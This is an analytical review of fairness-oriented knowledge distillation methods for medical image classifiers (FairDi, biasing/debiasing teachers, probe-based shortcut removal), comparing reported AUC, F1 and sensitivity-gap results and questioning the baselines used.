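CKD averages a teacher's responses to cancel the effect of the sensitive attribute. FairDi, the method in *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), does nearly the opposite by training a specialist teacher for each group, which keeps anything useful for diagnosing that group in particular.

Training has three steps. First, one network learns from all the patients, with extra weight on difficult images and on groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. That network is then frozen, and each group gets its own final layer, trained only on that group's images. Finally, the student, which is another new final layer on the same frozen network, learns from everyone. For a patient in group a, its loss is

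L = λ · τ² · KL( student ‖ teacher for group a ) + (1 − λ) · w · H(true label, student)

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, τ is the temperature, and w is the weight from the first step. Masroor and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so the student learns mostly from the teachers. Training compares the student's probabilities for a man's image with those of the men's teacher, and for a woman's image with those of the women's teacher. Once trained, the student can classify an image without being given the patient's group. Each teacher adds only about 500 parameters to a shared network of 11 million.

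### Did FairDi raise the worst group or lower the best?

Masroor and colleagues tested FairDi on five collections. HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain images of skin conditions, which the classifier sorts into malignant and other. HAM10000's "benign" class includes basal cell carcinoma, which is a cancer. PAPILA has 420 photographs of the retina, some showing glaucoma. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, which the classifier sorts by whether they show any abnormality. Each attribute has two groups, such as patients up to 60 and over 60. The best group's AUC below is the worst group's AUC plus the published gap.

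| Ordinary training → FairDi | Overall AUC (%) | Worst group (%) | Best group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, age | 90.00 → 94.47 | 77.53 → 92.66 | 92.25 → 94.67 | 14.72 → 2.01 |
| HAM10000, sex | 85.20 → 95.60 | 83.12 → 95.53 | 86.43 → 95.53 | 3.31 → 0.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tone | 91.51 → 94.17 | 90.67 → 94.06 | 94.37 → 94.26 | 3.70 → 0.20 |
| PAPILA, age | 64.98 → 98.07 | 53.22 → 98.06 | 78.12 → 100.00 | 24.90 → 1.94 |
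| PAPILA, sex | 78.40 → 95.72 | 78.04 → 95.08 | 78.12 → 98.57 | 0.08 → 3.49 |
| CheXpert, age | 88.09 → 87.35 | 78.36 → 85.02 | 88.69 → 87.83 | 10.33 → 2.81 |
| CheXpert, sex | 88.09 → 87.97 | 88.07 → 87.68 | 88.09 → 88.42 | 0.02 → 0.74 |
| CheXpert, race | 87.92 → 87.88 | 87.84 → 87.83 | 88.00 → 87.93 | 0.16 → 0.10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 86.40 → 87.93 | 81.06 → 85.55 | 86.38 → 89.36 | 5.32 → 3.81 |
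| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 86.45 → 87.76 | 85.62 → 86.89 | 87.03 → 88.41 | 1.41 → 1.52 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 86.26 → 88.11 | 85.52 → 87.14 | 86.37 → 88.74 | 0.85 → 1.60 |

Most of the fairness gain came from raising the worst group's AUC, which went up in nine of the eleven comparisons. The best group's AUC went up in eight. The clearest trade-off was for age in CheXpert, where the worst group gained 6.66 points while the best group and the overall AUC each lost a little under a point. The gap between the two groups grew in four comparisons. In three of these, both groups improved but the best group improved more. In the fourth, sex in CheXpert, the worst group lost 0.39 points.

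Averaged over the eleven comparisons, overall AUC rose from 84.85% to 91.37%, but PAPILA accounts for 70% of that rise. PAPILA has only 15 glaucoma images from patients aged 60 or under, and a fifth of the data was set aside for testing, so the result for that group depends on about three images of diseased eyes. The gains were much smaller in the six comparisons on chest X-rays, which used hundreds of thousands of images. AUC rose by an average of 0.6 points, and the gap shrank from 3.0 points to 1.8.

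### How much did the teachers add?

Most of the improvement came before the teachers were used. The first step alone produced about three quarters of the gain in average AUC, bringing it to 89.76%. It also produced about four fifths of the reduction in the gap, which was 5.89 points with ordinary training, 2.49 after the first step and 1.66 for the finished student.

The teachers' results also raise doubt about how much the last step, distillation, contributes. On HAM10000, a final layer trained only on images from men raised the AUC for women from 92.76% to 94.75%. That gain can't come from knowledge specific to women, so retraining the final layer must help for some other reason. The published comparisons don't include a student layer retrained without teachers, so they don't show how much of the remaining gain comes from distillation.

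The ordinary network may also have been a weak baseline. On HAM10000, with patients grouped by sex, its AUC is 85.20% in the main results but 88.90% in a smaller experiment in the same paper. FairDi also used CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. On PAPILA, adding CutMix to ordinary training raised AUC from 84.33% to 91.42%, although the gap between the sexes grew from 1.8 to 15.0 points.

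Earlier evidence makes it especially important to compare against well-tuned ordinary training. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, found that none was significantly better than ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that well-tuned ordinary training can match or beat specialised methods, and that random changes to the training images improved both accuracy and fairness on several data sets.

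FairDi's advantage over ordinary training shrank when Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues retested it on harder divisions of patients, such as eight combinations of sex and age in HAM10000 (*Fairness Beyond Demographics*, 2026). Averaged over three datasets, FairDi reduced the gap between groups from 10.53 points to 8.24, a 22% reduction compared with 72% in the original study. The worst group's score still rose from 82.13% to 85.11%, and FairDi remained the best of the seven methods.

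The same study then replaced the demographic groups with clusters of similar-looking images, and FairDi's gap fell further, to 6.66 points. Debiasify's clusters had also worked better than true skin-tone labels on the Fitzpatrick photographs. The proof for the cluster version of FairDi doesn't explain its success, because it assumes that each cluster contains only one demographic group, but every cluster in HAM10000 mixes women with men and older patients with younger ones.

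Equal AUCs can also hide unequal diagnoses, as *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) points out. Suppose a classifier scores every sick woman 0.4 and every healthy woman 0.2, but every sick man 0.8 and every healthy man 0.6. The AUC is 100% for both sexes. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the classifier calls every woman healthy and every man sick. FairDi's results don't include error rates at a fixed cut-off, so they don't show whether it achieved equalized odds.

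### Two biased teachers for skin conditions

Pundhir, Raman and Singh (2024), in *Biasing & Debiasing based Approach Towards Fair Knowledge Transfer for Equitable Skin Analysis*, also train a teacher for each group, but their student can learn from both teachers about the same patient. They call it "biasing" when the student copies the teacher for the patient's own group and "debiasing" when it copies the other one. For skin tone, the loss is

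L = H(true label, student) + α · KL(light-skin images, light-skin teacher) + β · KL(dark-skin images, dark-skin teacher) + γ · KL(light-skin images, dark-skin teacher) + δ · KL(dark-skin images, light-skin teacher)

Each KL term measures how much the student differs from the named teacher on the named images. Pundhir and colleagues set α and γ to 0.99, β to 0.001 and δ to 0.01. Nearly all of the distillation therefore concerns patients with light skin, the group served worse in this test.

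The table gives F1 scores. Fitzpatrick17k here has 114 skin conditions, and ISIC-2019 has nine kinds of skin lesion. "Own teacher only" means the student copied one teacher at full weight on images of the worse-served group.

| F1 (%) | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k, ordinary training | 47.3 (light skin) | 54.6 (dark skin) | 51.0 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, own teacher only | 51.9 | 54.7 | 53.3 |
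| Fitzpatrick17k, full method | 52.1 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| ISIC-2019, ordinary training | 72.3 (men) | 74.6 (women) | 73.5 |
| ISIC-2019, own teacher only | 73.5 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| ISIC-2019, full method | 73.9 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

The full method raised average accuracy and almost closed the gap between groups on both data sets, but some of the narrowing came from lower accuracy for the better-off group. On Fitzpatrick17k, the simpler version had already raised accuracy for patients with light skin without lowering it for those with dark skin. Adding the other terms raised accuracy for light skin by another 0.1 points and lowered it for dark skin by 2.1. On ISIC-2019, the full method was clearly better than the simpler one, and accuracy for women was only 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training.

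An average over 114 conditions can also hide differences in individual ones. The gap in F1 between skin tones fell by 92%, but a measure of equalized odds that compares the groups condition by condition fell only from 0.182 to 0.149. The teachers were larger networks than the students, so ordinary distillation might explain some of the gain in accuracy. The skin-tone results for MFD, one of the rival methods, are identical to another method's in every column, so at least one of the two sets must be a copying error.

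### Shortcuts at different depths

Boland and colleagues study artefacts instead of patients' characteristics. They added shortcuts to chest X-rays from CheXpert and skin images from ISIC 2017. The diffuse shortcut is faint noise over the whole image, which imitates the traces of a scanner. The localised shortcut is a small square, in a fixed or random position, which imitates a hospital tag or a medical device.

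To find where a network picks up each shortcut, the researchers attached a small classifier, called a probe, to every layer and measured how far its predictions were from 50%. With noise, the predictions were far too confident from the earliest layers. With squares, the excess confidence appeared only in later layers, probably because recognising a shape takes more processing than recognising a texture. A teacher that corrects only the final answer doesn't prevent the intermediate layers from using either shortcut.

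Their student therefore has to match a teacher's probes as well as its final output:

L = H(true label, student) + Σ KL( student's probe i ‖ teacher's probe i ), summed over the layers i

Suppose noise leads an early probe in the student to give a 95% probability of pneumothorax, while the teacher's probe gives 55%. The penalty for that layer is 0.41. If the student's probe gave 60% instead, the penalty would be 0.005.

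The teacher learns from a clean subset, 20% of the training images, and the student gets the other 80%. Clean images were easy to get here because the researchers had added the artefacts themselves. A hospital would need someone to pick out images without drains, tags or other clues, and that person would need some idea of what to look for.

In the hardest test, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in all of the student's training images. The sensitivity gap below is the difference in how often a classifier detects the disease in sick patients when their images contain the shortcut and when they don't. The outside images come from MIMIC-CXR for X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k for skin, and contain no planted shortcuts.

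| | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, random square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap in sensitivity (points)** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 84.4 |
| Distilling the final output only | 83.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 | 81.3 | 61.7 | – |
| Distilling the middle layers too | 37.7 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
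| Ordinary training, clean data | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| **AUC on outside images (%)** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 46.1 | 54.8 | 68.8 | 64.5 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| Distilling the middle layers too | 73.3 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Ordinary training, clean data | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

(The dash replaces a figure that appears to be a copying error, because that column repeats the one for X-rays.)

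Accuracy and fairness rose together in all six tests, and most of the improvement came from distilling the middle layers. Training the student only on a clean teacher's final output left large gaps, much as students of debiased teachers became biased on CelebA. On outside images, the student did better than a network trained on clean data in four of six comparisons, so distillation seems to do more than remove the shortcut. However, the outside skin test had only 138 images.

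Distillation somewhat reduced sensitivity for sick patients whose X-rays had a square added. When a fixed square marked 95% of the sick patients' X-rays in training, ordinary training produced a classifier that detected the disease in 99.3% of sick patients with a square and 8.1% of those without. With distillation, the rates were 86.2% and 77.3%. The drop from 99.3% to 86.2% is acceptable because the original classifier was mostly detecting squares.

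A version without a teacher, which pushed every probe's prediction towards 50%, also removed most of the gap. In the X-rays with a fixed square, it left a gap of 10.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the teacher's student. But its AUC was 67.7%, compared with the student's 74.7%, and was also lower in the other five tests. So the teacher mainly improved accuracy. The rival methods, including Group DRO, had no source of clean information like the teacher, and the main results don't show how well the teacher would do by itself.

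The clean subset can be small but has to be fairly clean. Even 56 skin images were enough to reduce bias substantially. When 5% of the sick patients' images in the teacher's data contained noise or a fixed square, the student did noticeably worse, while random squares did little harm even at 15%.

The last test used SimBA, a set of computer-generated 3D brain scans in which the shortcut is a subtle change in the shape of the brain. The validation images had the same bias as the training images. Distillation still reduced the gap in sensitivity significantly, though the gap remained larger than with training on unbiased scans.

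### Causal arguments and patients' attributes

None of the methods tested on patient characteristics is based on a causal argument. FairDi, the two biased teachers and Debiasify were tested on age, sex, race or skin tone, but none uses a causal diagram to decide what the student should learn. Boland and colleagues' method also uses distillation without a causal argument, and they leave patient demographics to future work. TIPMI starts from a causal diagram, but the shortcut in its knee X-rays was an artificially added black box. CFKD, which relies on a teacher's causal judgement, was tested on traces of the source hospital in Camelyon17 images and on follicle size.

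These methods would be difficult to extend to patient attributes such as age. Boland and colleagues' teacher needs images without the shortcut, but every patient has an age. The closest substitute would be a subset in which the disease is equally common at every age, and a teacher trained on it couldn't learn how age really affects risk.

CKD would need edited scans, and Parikh and colleagues warn that changing a demographic attribute may also change anatomy, other illnesses and how a disease appears. Suppose software edits an X-ray of a 40-year-old's knee to look like a 70-year-old's. If the edit narrows the joint space, it may change the diagnosis, but if it leaves the space unchanged, it may omit part of what ageing does to a knee.
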